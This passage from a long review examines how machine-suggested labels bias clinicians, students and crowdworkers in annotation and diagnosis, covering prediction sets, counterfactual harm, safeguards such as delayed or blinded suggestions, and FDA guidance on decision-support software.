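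The flags had no noticeable effect on how often people changed wrong labels or on their accuracy with low-confidence ones. One participant said they did "not pay too much attention to the symbols". With only five people in the group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the comments suggest that participants barely used the flags.

This makes it harder to explain the accepted errors as a sensible way to save effort, because someone who wanted to spend as little time as possible checking would have had good reason to start with the red marks.

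### Wrong labels with plausible names

Participants accepted some pre-filled labels that were wrong. One patient had a persistent cough, and the software labelled "persistent" as "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Ten of the 14 or 15 participants who had pre-filled labels accepted it. Another patient had apical ballooning, in which the tip of the heart bulges. The software suggested "balloon dilatation", a procedure that uses a balloon to widen a narrow passage, and six participants accepted it.

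Participants could have caught both errors using information in the interface. It showed the type of each concept, so they could see that "balloon dilatation" was a procedure, whereas the note described a medical problem. A button next to each label opened its definition, but nobody who accepted these labels used it.

"Persistence" resembles the right label only in its wording, unlike "ultrasonography" in the echo case. Few clinicians would knowingly record that a patient with a cough was showing mental perseverance, so the ten participants probably missed the error. Levy and colleagues similarly describe these choices as snap judgements based on the concept's name.

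These cases also show the limits of the 17% average. Most of the accepted errors were one-offs, but an error with a convincing name can mislead two-thirds of the people who see it. A second clinician checking the same pre-filled label would then catch far fewer errors than the average suggests.

### Highlights that should not have been there

Participants were somewhat worse at removing highlights from text that didn't need a label. The five who saw these highlights kept 33% of them on average, and the lowest rate was 16%. The researchers had taken the errors from two widely used labelling programs, cTAKES and MetaMap. Two of the five participants kept a highlight that ran from one sentence into the next ("medical conditions. Exam"), and three kept "of the superior segment branch", which includes unnecessary words.

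No one in the other groups highlighted any of the examples the researchers describe, so the pre-filled highlights almost certainly caused these mistakes. By contrast, participants might have made some of the labelling errors on their own.

The paper describes adding 21 extra highlights but reports the results as a share of 32. The larger number fits the results better, because 5 out of 32 rounds to 16% and no whole number out of 21 does. Perhaps the software repeated some of the 21 phrases elsewhere in the notes.

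People who kept more of the wrong highlights also tended to accept more wrong labels, with a correlation of 0.70. The researchers take this as a sign that some people trust automation more than others, whatever form it takes. But only five people saw the extra highlights, and with so few, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

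### Phrases that people stopped labelling

The pre-filled labels also led people to overlook phrases that the software had left blank. These phrases needed human attention most, because the software had found no exact match for them. Participants with pre-filled labels highlighted a median of 58% of these phrases, compared with 74% for participants without the labels. The additional misses are omission errors.

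The 74% comes from only three people, so the comparison between groups is weak evidence. It is better to compare participants with their own performance in the first stage, when nobody had pre-filled labels. On similar phrases, people who still had no pre-filled labels improved by an average of 4%, while people who now had them dropped by an average of 12%. Only one person with pre-filled labels did better than before.

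The drop was greatest for terms made up of several concepts. Participants with pre-filled labels highlighted a median of 31% of these terms, compared with 64% for those without. All three participants without pre-filled labels marked "RV thrombus" (a clot in the right side of the heart), but only 46% of the others did. A pre-filled label on part of a term may have made the whole term look finished.

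Agrawal and colleagues had hoped that pre-filling the easy labels would let annotators concentrate on the hardest 20% to 30% of cases. The project page for the annotation software, *PRAnCER*, also promotes its features as a way to spend time on harder examples. In this experiment, however, people with pre-filled labels labelled fewer of those harder examples. This is especially concerning if developers train the next version of the software on the resulting records.

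Participants didn't notice the change. In the final survey, all of them said that pre-filled labels had made it easier to find the remaining phrases. One said they had double-checked for missing phrases, but the share of harder phrases they found had fallen from 63% to 37%. People who lose attention like this are unlikely to report it, so the researchers would have reached the wrong conclusion from surveys alone. The size of a person's drop was not clearly related to how well they had done in the first stage.

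### How much time the pre-filled labels saved

Participants took a median of 5 seconds to confirm a correct pre-filled label, compared with 7 seconds to choose one from scratch. But when the pre-filled label was wrong, they were an average of 5 seconds slower than people who started from scratch. If 85% of the labels are correct, the net saving is roughly:

$$0.85 \times 2 - 0.15 \times 5 \approx 1 \text{ second per label}$$

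For 340 labels across three notes, this saves between five and six minutes. Each extra highlight took about 5 seconds to consider or remove, so 21 to 32 of them would offset between a third and a half of that saving.

The fastest participants tended to make more errors. Some accepted pre-filled labels in less than a second and went through them all before returning to the rest of the text. That is barely enough time to read a label, let alone compare it with the note, which again suggests that many of these participants missed the errors. One of the most careful participants took almost twice as long as the median.

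### What the experiment can be used for

Levy and colleagues conclude that adding suggestion lists to software like theirs is unlikely to cause much bias. Their results support this when users know where the list tends to fail. In those cases, people searched more than 80% of the time and did about as well as people with no list. The conclusion is less convincing for lists that fail unpredictably. A software update could create a similar problem by dropping labels that users expect, at least until they learn where the new list fails.

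It is also unclear how the results would carry over to a hospital. Participants knew that a wrong label would not harm any patient, and the researchers acknowledge that people might take more care if their decisions had consequences. On the other hand, participants had no waiting patients or other work to distract them. They also always had a search bar, so the experiment did not test what people do when the system accepts only the labels on the list.

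The researchers propose several remedies they did not test, none of which would make a missing label quicker to find. One is to have one person label the note without pre-filled labels and a second person add anything the software found that the first person missed. Another is to highlight phrases without filling in the labels, so that people have to choose each label themselves. The software could also plant errors and alert anyone who accepts them, or offer less help to people who seem to trust it too much.

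## Other studies of annotators given suggested labels

In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, clinicians corrected most of the wrong labels the software had filled in. Other researchers have given suggested labels to subject experts, students, crowdworkers and professional coders. Some of these studies report almost no bias, while others report that people adopted most of the suggestions. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the studies counted as a right answer.

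### Experts, students and crowdworkers

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports the most reassuring result. Experts in two fields divided written diagnostic reasoning into segments and labeled the kind of thinking in each. Suggestions made the experts faster and improved their performance, and the researchers found no noteworthy bias.

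One possible sign of bias is that people accept a growing share of suggestions as they come to trust the machine. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, took this test from Schulz and colleagues and applied it to 21 social science students. The students labelled tweets as supporting government measures against Covid-19, opposing them, commenting neutrally or being unrelated. Seven students worked without suggestions and seven saw suggestions from a fixed model. The other seven started with the same model, which then retrained on each student's own labels. (The researchers later dropped one student from this last group, who had spent less than a second per tweet and accepted almost everything.)

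Each student labelled 200 tweets, and the researchers scored 60 of them against expert labels. Accuracy was 71% without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model and 83% with the retrained one.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the 60 tweets came from the 200 the researchers had used to train the model. The fixed model's suggestions matched the expert label on 97% of those 60, but the model was only 68% accurate on tweets held back from training. Each student therefore saw about two wrong suggestions among the scored tweets, too few to show how well students resist bad advice. Students would have scored 97% by accepting every suggestion, so their lower scores mean they also rejected some correct ones.

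Students rejected many suggestions. In the fixed-model group, they changed 99 labels from "comment" to "unrelated", 88 from "comment" to "support" or "refute", and 101 from "support" to "comment" or "unrelated". For example, the model mislabeled a tweet about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip as a comment on government measures. The acceptance rate was nearly the same in both rounds (73% and 72%), and Beck and colleagues conclude that the students remained critical.

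The corrections show that students were reading the tweets, but not how many wrong suggestions they accepted, because most of the tweets had no expert label. The steady acceptance rate is also weak evidence, because a student who accepted half of the wrong suggestions throughout would have a steady rate too.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a much stronger effect among 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, the workers read quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and the crowd's labels were those that at least three of them chose. Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When the workers saw GPT-4's labels, the share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented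 them.

Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without them, although some of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident, but they did no better or worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

These workers chose from a short set of labels rather than a vocabulary of 400,000 concepts, so the effort of searching can't explain why they followed GPT-4's suggestions. It also isn't clear that they were making mistakes, because the task was subjective and people agreed only moderately even without suggestions. The suggestions may have led some workers to accept a poor label and reminded others of a good one they had overlooked.

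### Professional coders

Two recent trials tested suggestions on people who code medical records or have done so. Both used ICD-10, the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use for billing and statistics.

Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, analysed data from 15 nurses, coding experts and physicians in Norway and Sweden. Each coded ten long and ten short discharge summaries, one set with software that suggested five to seven codes and the other without it. Accuracy was 67% with the software and 62% without it on long notes, and 70% and 60% on short notes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the median time for a long note was 46% lower with the software.

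Nobody coded long notes both ways, so each comparison is between two small groups of different people. The reference answers also came mostly from one senior coder. These limitations aside, participants got about a third of the codes wrong even with the software's help. The averages don't show how many of these errors happened because the right code was missing from the list, but the researchers could look into this because the software logged whether people accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion.

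*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 13-week trial at a Taiwanese hospital in which AI assistance made ten certified coders faster while their accuracy remained stable. The coders used the models in their daily work, so the trial is stronger evidence about ordinary working conditions. But average accuracy can remain stable even when accuracy falls on the cases where the AI fails, as it did for the clinicians whose lists lacked the right label.

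The table below gives model quality as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model assigns wrong labels or misses correct ones.

| Study | Annotators | Quality of the suggestions | Comparison without suggestions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 21 students | 97% right on the scored tweets, 68% on held-out tweets | Separate group | Accuracy of 91% with the fixed model, 71% without |
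| Schroeder and colleagues | 410 crowdworkers | Unaided crowd chose 40% of GPT-4's labels | Separate group | Crowd chose 81–87% of GPT-4's labels |
| Chomutare and colleagues | 15 nurses, coding experts and physicians | F1 of 0.88 for the model's top five codes | Each person worked both ways, on different notes | Accuracy 5 to 10 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Dai and colleagues | 10 certified coders | F1 of about 0.78 for the best model | Manual coding | Faster, with accuracy maintained |

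### Why the results differ

The students and the crowdworkers may have behaved more alike than they appear from the headline results. In both experiments, people who saw suggestions gave answers closer to the model's. Beck and colleagues used expert labels both to train their model and to score the students, so following the model usually raised a student's score. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4 with an unaided crowd that often disagreed with it, so following GPT-4 looked like distortion.

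The students' label counts make it hard to tell whether the suggestions biased them or helped them learn. Without suggestions, they labelled 35% of tweets "comment" and 40% "unrelated". With the fixed model's suggestions, they labelled 42% "comment" and 33% "unrelated". The model tended to suggest "comment" for unrelated tweets, so this shift could be bias. But the experts had labelled 45% of their tweets "comment", so the students may have been learning from the suggestions. With seven people in a group, some of the difference could also be chance.

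Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the measured effect of AI advice depends on the reference answers. They asked 51 high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, before and after seeing the output of a deliberately imperfect model. The X-rays came from a public collection whose labels had also been used to train the model. When scored against those labels, the students changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the model's output.

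A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and judged 23 of the 50 too ambiguous for a yes-or-no answer. Most of the apparent benefit had come from those 23 images. On the other 27, scored by the panel's grades, the advice helped 61 times and did harm 40 times. The panel isn't a perfect reference either. Its members agreed only slightly in their initial grades, and Baltay and colleagues don't claim it was closer to the truth.

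Expertise probably matters as well, because an expert often has an answer in mind before reading the suggestion, while an untrained student may have nothing to compare it with. But the experts in these studies also had different tasks and machines, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise. A better test would give experts and novices the same suggestions, including a known set of wrong ones.

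### How accurate current models are at clinical coding

Dai and colleagues trained several generations of model on the same hospital records, which contained almost 12,000 different diagnosis codes. The older models missed many codes. BERT, a 2018 language model, reached an F1 of 0.47 because it found only 32% of the codes that applied. Their best model, a medical language model with about 7 billion parameters, reached 0.78. Models did better on only the 50 most common codes, with several scoring close to 0.88.

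Extracting facts from a report into a fixed form is easier. *Digital Registrar*, a system for cancer pathology reports, uses a language model with about 20 billion parameters that a hospital can run on its own computers. On reports from one Taiwanese hospital, it filled in an average of 92% of fields correctly across ten organs.

Accuracy varied widely around that average. For breast cancer, the system got one type of tumour stage right in 99% of reports and another in 80%. It matched the reference answer for distant metastasis only 16% of the time, mainly because reports and reference answers differed in how they recorded an absence of evidence. Reviewers can concentrate on a few fields if they know about these differences, but may check too little if they are told only the 92% average.

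These are small models by 2026 standards, so larger ones may well do better. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the 85% that the best system achieved in the 2019 competition, which asked models to label individual phrases.

### How an accepted error becomes a right answer

Suppose a clinician accepts "ultrasonography" for "echo". The consequences could unfold as follows:

1. The hospital adds the record to a collection of human-approved labels, and developers treat it as a reference answer.
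2. They train a new model on the collection, and it learns to suggest "ultrasonography" for "echo".
3. They test the model on other records from the same collection, which contain the same mistake. The model gets credit for repeating it, while a model that suggests "echocardiogram" loses a mark.

A simple calculation shows how much this could inflate a score. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *r* the share of its errors that reviewers accept. If reviewers also accept all of its correct labels, its measured accuracy is:

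$$a + (1-a) \times r$$

If a model is 80% accurate and reviewers accept 17% of its errors (the median in the experiment by Levy and colleagues), its measured accuracy will be 83%. If they accept 60% of its errors, it will be 92%.

The same process also lowers the measured accuracy of competing models. Suppose a second model is also 80% accurate, but its errors are unrelated to the first model's and never match the reference answers by chance. If reviewers accepted 60% of the first model's errors, 12% of the reference answers are wrong. The second model then scores about 70% (0.80 × 0.88), while the first scores 92%. A hospital choosing between these equally accurate models would see a gap of 22 points.

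Researchers often use agreement between annotators to check data quality, but it doesn't reliably reveal the problem, because agreement can rise when everyone sees the same suggestion, whether or not the suggestion is right. Among the students in the Covid-19 study, agreement rose from 0.48 to 0.78 with the fixed model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the crowdworkers, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

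Records also contained many errors before machines suggested labels. Chomutare and colleagues cite a Swedish finding that 22% of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were wrong, and acknowledge that unverified codes in their own training data may have affected their model. Suggestions might remove some of these errors, but they could also lead annotators who would have made different mistakes to make the same ones.

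### What researchers have measured

Showing annotators a model's suggested labels does inflate the model's scores, at least for subjective labels. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against labels from the unaided crowd. The same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score for Llama, a second language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

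The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded about the community. The unaided crowd found 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, the crowd found 19, making this one of the more common personal motives.

GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with the unaided crowd, so labels influenced by GPT-4 could also favour Llama over a model that answered more like people.

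There is less evidence that the next model learns the errors. Beck and colleagues trained new models on each group's labels and tested them on the expert-labelled tweets. Models trained on labels from students who had seen suggestions did better than those trained on the unaided students' labels, perhaps because the suggestions passed on what the experts knew. The test may have favoured the groups with suggestions, though, since the model that made the suggestions was trained on the same expert-labelled tweets. Retraining that model on each student's labels didn't generally lead students to accept more suggestions, although individuals varied and the retraining covered only 70 tweets each.

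None of these studies followed a wrong clinical code through several generations of models, so that part of the loop remains a plausible concern. Researchers in other specialist fields have raised the concern without measuring it. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes software in which experts edit a language model's assessment of whether a clinical trial is at risk of bias. Its developers can count the edits, but they acknowledge that seeing the model's answer may have influenced the experts and leave measuring that influence to future work.

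### Keeping judgements independent

One safeguard is to show the machine's label only after the annotator has made a first judgement. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt*, where annotators labelled what short sentences reveal about the speaker, such as age or gender. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements between annotators and the model, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The researchers chose this order to limit anchoring but did not compare it with showing the model's label immediately. A model had also helped draft the labelling guidelines, so it may have indirectly influenced the first judgements.

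The knee X-ray study used the same order, so we can estimate how many errors the advice caused. Scored against the collection's labels, students' final answers matched a wrong AI answer about 400 times. But students changed a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times, so they had already made at least 85% of those errors before seeing the advice. Their first answers were also 60.4% accurate, the same as their answers in a separate session without AI. But Baltay and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so their results don't show whether the delay prevented any errors.

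Another approach is to hide which label came from the machine. Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) did this in *When Hate Meets Facts*, a study of claims in online hate speech. A person and a language model labelled each claim separately. If they disagreed, a second person saw both labels in random order, without knowing who had chosen which, and could pick either or enter a third. The best model agreed with the first person on just under 60% of claims, so the second person still had many disagreements to settle.

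Ocampo and colleagues compared the whole procedure with fully human labelling and report that it maintained quality with less effort. They did not test the blinding on its own. The procedure can also miss mistakes that the person and the model share, because those claims normally never reach the judge.

In the crowdworker experiment, one group saw "Suggested tags" and another saw "Suggested tags from AI", and both adopted most of the suggestions. Hiding that a label comes from a machine may therefore do little to reduce adoption when it is the only suggestion on the screen. A judge who sees two conflicting labels at least knows that one of them must be wrong.

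A second language model used as a checker may not judge independently. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), models corrected about 22% of earlier errors when they judged without seeing the previous label, but only 11% when they saw it along with related information. In another test, wrong labels presented the same way led models to abandon 17 of 167 correct answers. The related information may account for some of the effect, but it is safest to hide both the label and the related information from the checker.

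People can also finish their labels first and use a model to look for mistakes afterwards. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* describes a test of this on details of brain scans. Graduate students were 94.2% accurate and the model 95.6%, while a human process with several rounds of review reached 99.6%. The researchers found the remaining human errors by examining cases where the model's labels differed from the human ones. The 99.6% figure may be slightly too high, because this comparison can't reveal errors that the people and the model shared.

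Developers who need machine-made labels to train a model can still test it on a separate set of human labels. *Auto-Features* (2026) reports doing this for descriptions of car features. If the people who labelled the test set never saw the machine's suggestions, a model trained on the machine's mistakes does not score higher for repeating them.

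## Lists that omit the right answer, and systems that allow only listed answers

A physician who doubts every diagnosis on a list must think of the right disease before looking it up, whereas a coder can search for a term like "echocardiogram". If the system accepts only listed diagnoses, the physician can't enter the right one even after thinking of it.

### Physicians with incomplete lists of diagnoses

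Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, gave 16 short case histories to 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. Software had compiled the histories from real patients, who were all admitted to hospital within a day of their visit. The histories contained symptoms and vital signs but no other test results. Physicians had two minutes per case and could write up to three diagnoses, and the answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

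Eleven of the physicians also saw the software's ten most likely diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that this list contained the right diagnosis in eight and omitted it in the other eight. The remaining eleven physicians saw the same histories without a list, as a baseline.

| Cases | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% | +11 points |
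| Right diagnosis missing | 30.7% | 38.6% | −8 points |
| All 16 | 57.4% | 56.3% | +1 point |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The evidence for a contrast between the top two rows is slightly stronger. The list's effect was 19 points better when it contained the right diagnosis, and a rough test that treats all 352 answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.04. But the answers came from 22 people and 16 cases, so they aren't independent, and the result is only suggestive.

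When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, the accuracy of physicians who saw the list fell from 84% to 31%. The list doesn't explain all of that 53-point drop, because unaided physicians, who never saw a list, dropped by 34 points on the same cases. The cases the AI got wrong were mostly just harder. Harada and colleagues suggest that physicians' accuracy may depend on the AI's, partly because physicians did much better on the cases the AI got right, but that comparison includes the unaided physicians.

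### What the physicians wrote when the list was wrong

In a second analysis of the trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), the same researchers measured the share of physicians' written diagnoses that also appeared on the AI's list. When the list lacked the right answer, the share was 56% among physicians who saw it and 40% among those who didn't. So the list probably accounts for about 16 points of the overlap, and the rest are wrong diagnoses that physicians would have considered anyway.

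Across all the cases, the list influenced the physicians' first choice less (10 points) than their second and third (18 and 19 points). Perhaps they trusted their own leading diagnosis and used the list to fill the remaining lines. This can still do harm, because a listed diagnosis may replace a correct one that the physician would otherwise have written on the third line.

Physicians with the list gave 61 wrong answers on the cases where it omitted the correct diagnosis, and most of these answers included a diagnosis of the physician's own. Harada and colleagues counted a commission error only when every diagnosis a physician wrote was a wrong one from the list. They found 26 such errors, which leaves at least 35 wrong answers that included a diagnosis from outside the list.

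Some participants said the list had occasionally felt wrong, though only by intuition. Others said it might have swayed them when they couldn't judge whether it was right. Most residents and senior physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns read the list first. Interns also made the most commission errors (25% of their answers, compared with 9% for senior physicians), but only three interns and four senior physicians saw the list.

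### How a prediction set works

A top-ten list has ten entries however uncertain the software is. A prediction set is a list that grows when the case is hard and shrinks when it is easy. Developers often build one by conformal prediction, a method that lets them choose in advance how often the set should contain the right label. This rate is called coverage. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, use the following version:

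1. Train a classifier that gives every possible label a score between 0 and 1.
2. Collect *m* further cases whose right labels are known, and subtract the right label's score from 1 in each. A high result means that the classifier gave the right label a poor score.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the result at position (*m* + 1) × coverage, rounded up.
4. For a new case, display every label whose own result is no higher than the cutoff.

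With 99 known cases and 90% coverage, the cutoff is the 90th result. If that result is 0.80, the set includes every label with a score of at least 0.20. For a new patient with scores of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.25 for heart failure and 0.12 for asthma, the physician sees pneumonia and heart failure. If the patient has asthma, this is one of the cases in which the set omits the correct label.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 known cases, the result for the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls at or below the cutoff in 90 of those places, so the set has a 90% chance of including the true diagnosis. This holds even for a bad classifier, but its sets have to be very long to reach that coverage.

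The 90% is an average over all patients, so coverage can be higher or lower for a particular kind of patient. If 950 people have common diseases and their sets contain the right diagnosis 93% of the time, while 50 people have rare diseases and their sets contain it 33% of the time, overall coverage is 90%, but two-thirds of the people with rare diseases get a set without their diagnosis. The actual rate for a particular system also depends on which cases the developers used to set the cutoff. With 99 cases, it will typically be about 3 points above or below 90%. It can be much further from 90% if the patients change or if the "known" labels contain errors.

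After examining the patient, a physician should not assign a 90% chance to the set containing the right diagnosis. If the physician has good evidence of asthma and the set doesn't include it, the set is probably wrong.

### An expert who knows the missing answer

Suppose an expert labels 1,000 cases with sets that have 90% coverage, so 900 sets contain the right label and 100 don't. Working alone, the expert would be right in 700 of the 900 and 60 of the 100. The table compares what might happen under different rules, with invented numbers:

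| | Right label in the set (900 cases) | Right label missing (100 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| Must choose from the set | 810 | 0 | 810 |
| May leave the set, and judges well when to do so | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| May leave the set, but judges badly | 740 | 30 | 770 |

Requiring the expert to choose from the set raises accuracy by 5 points, because ruling out wrong labels helps in more cases than it hurts. But in 60 cases the expert had the right answer and the software did not allow it, so the expert had to enter a wrong label even if they noticed the error.

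These errors are also very hard to find later. A hospital that used the records to check the software's coverage would find every recorded label in the set, because the system allowed no others.

When experts must choose from the suggested set, their accuracy also can't exceed the set's coverage. A specialist who is right 95% of the time working alone would lose at least 5 percentage points with sets that have 90% coverage. In the trial by Harada and colleagues, the lists contained the right diagnosis in only half of the cases, by design. If physicians had been required to choose from those lists, their accuracy could have been at most 50%, compared with the 57% they achieved when they could write any diagnosis.

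### A large test of binding and optional sets

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared the two kinds of system with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers. Participants sorted photographs distorted with visual noise into 16 everyday categories, such as chair, truck and dog. In the strict version, they could choose only from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick a category outside it.

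People did better with the strict version at every competitive coverage setting. Without a set, they were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier that produced the sets was right 84.8% of the time alone.

The paper calls these participants experts, but they were paid workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. This matters for the result because most of them were less accurate than the classifier, so a person who disagreed with the set was often mistaken. A specialist who is more accurate than the classifier would make fewer bad departures from the set and more good ones. The researchers recommend further studies with experts such as doctors, but point out that these would be expensive. Their own study, which included no such experts, cost £7,150.

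To explain why participants were more accurate with the strict version, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared two counts from the lenient version. Participants correctly chose a category outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. This comparison is unfair to the lenient version, because some of those wrong answers must have come from inside the set, and the strict version would have allowed them too. The second count should include only the times participants chose a category outside a set that contained the right one. The overall difference in accuracy doesn't depend on this explanation.

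The strict version restricted participants' choices only when the classifier had at least one reasonably strong candidate. Sometimes no category scored well enough to enter the set, and participants could then choose freely in both versions.

### Choosing how restrictive to be

A smaller set of suggested labels makes the choice easier but leaves out the right label more often. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez look for the setting at which people are most accurate, rather than fixing coverage at a round number such as 90%. They calculated the cutoffs from 120 images with known labels, which allows 120 different settings. Testing each one separately would take many answers from people.

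As a shortcut, they assume that a person who finds the right label in a large set would also have found it in any smaller set that still contained it. Each answer then settles at least half of the remaining settings, so each round of testing needs about 7 answers instead of 120.

No experiment can confirm this assumption, because a person can see an image for the first time only once. The data do support the weaker claim that people are, on average, more accurate with smaller sets that contain the right label, as long as the images aren't very easy. The shortcut also seems fairly robust. When the researchers scrambled the results to break the assumption on every image, accuracy at the setting they found was only 3.8% below the best possible.

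The assumption might fail more often in medicine. Seeing "heart failure" next to "pneumonia" could remind a physician to ask about swollen ankles, and the answer might settle the diagnosis in favour of pneumonia. A smaller set without "heart failure" would then make the physician less accurate.

### Counterfactual harm

The search for the most accurate setting ignores the 60 cases in which the expert would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, address this problem. They say that a system causes counterfactual harm when a person who labels a case correctly alone would have got it wrong with the system. If a set that contains the right label never misleads someone who would have chosen it anyway, the harm rate is:

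$$H = P(\text{person is right alone, and the set omits the right label})$$

In the invented example, *H* is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. *H* resembles the rate of harmful reversals, except that the person may never have changed their mind. A hospital can estimate *H* before using the system on patients by collecting clinicians' unaided answers and checking which answers the sets would have excluded.

The estimate is less precise if sets that contain the right label sometimes mislead people. Suppose only that such sets don't reduce accuracy on average. Working alone, the expert would be wrong in 200 of the 900 cases where the set contains the right label, so with the set they would be wrong in at most 200. In the worst case, those 200 errors would all be in cases the expert would have got right alone. The harm rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 26%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge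 that the range is often wide in their own data.

They also show how to keep harm below a chosen limit. If the sets would have excluded the person's correct answer in *k* out of *n* test cases, the rule is to use only settings for which:

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \text{limit}$$

For a limit of 1%, a hospital with 999 test cases could accept up to 9 exclusions. With 99 cases it could accept none, and with fewer it couldn't guarantee the limit unless it showed every label. The guarantee covers average harm under the stricter assumption, so average harm in a particular group of patients could still be much higher than 1%.

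Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the noisy photographs. Every setting that could hide a label caused some harm, and the settings with the highest average accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm. They treated all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for mislabelling a chair as an oven but not for missing a heart attack.

Restricting people to the listed answers can raise average accuracy without requiring them to learn when the machine is wrong, which they often do badly. The main objection is that it helps some patients at the expense of others. In the invented example, the restriction gives at least 110 patients a right label, but it gives 60 a wrong one even though their own clinician knew the right one. Someone who cares only about the total should accept this exchange, but anyone who thinks a clinician must never knowingly record a wrong diagnosis should reject it.

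The evidence for allowing only listed answers comes from amateurs looking at photographs, so it only weakly supports restricting specialists. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study in which a Google tool showed physicians and nurses a set of possible skin conditions, and diagnoses improved in about one of every 8 to 10 cases. That result supports showing clinicians a set, but not preventing them from choosing a diagnosis outside it.

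### Ways out of an incomplete list

How a "none of these" button affects accuracy depends on how good the expert is compared with the machine. Suppose the expert in the example presses it whenever their own answer is missing from the set. They will press it in all 60 cases where they know the right label and the set omits it, but they may also press it in up to 200 cases where the set contains the right label and their own answer is wrong. Fewer of a more accurate expert's presses would be mistakes.

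In the photograph study, clicking "Other" led directly to the remaining categories, and the person's choice was final. A hospital could instead send cases marked "Other" to a second reader. A mistaken click would then take extra time but wouldn't necessarily make the final label less accurate. The study didn't test this arrangement.

Free search helps experts who know the right label, and clinicians used it for most of the labels that Levy and colleagues had removed. It helps much less when experts have no better label in mind. The physicians in the Japanese trial could write any diagnosis, but they were right in only 31% of the cases with an incomplete list. More time, another test or a colleague's opinion would probably have helped them more than free search.

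The machine can also abstain by showing no suggestions when it has no strong candidate, so that a list of poor options doesn't influence the expert. The empty sets in the photograph study had this effect. Another approach, which Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez attribute to Babbar and colleagues, passes some cases to people without a set, which keeps the remaining sets shorter. But abstention depends on the machine's own scores. If it gives pneumonia a score of 0.95 when the patient has asthma, it will show pneumonia alone instead of abstaining.

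It is probably best for a system to suggest nothing when it has no strong candidate, and to let experts choose an answer outside the list when it does make suggestions. That option matters most when the system is confidently wrong, because it will still make suggestions then.

### Lists and single answers in American regulation

In the United States, the number of options that software shows can affect whether it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from that category, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on how it interprets the law in January 2026. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement, and must let the professional review the basis for its recommendations (FDA,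 2026).

In a presentation on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff explained that a list of options, ranked or not, meets the third criterion, but a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails it. However, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

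One of the agency's examples is software that lists possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", as long as a professional reviews and finalises the result. The exemption doesn't extend to urgent decisions. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can qualify, but not if it predicts an event within 24 hours. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people have too little time to consider other information.

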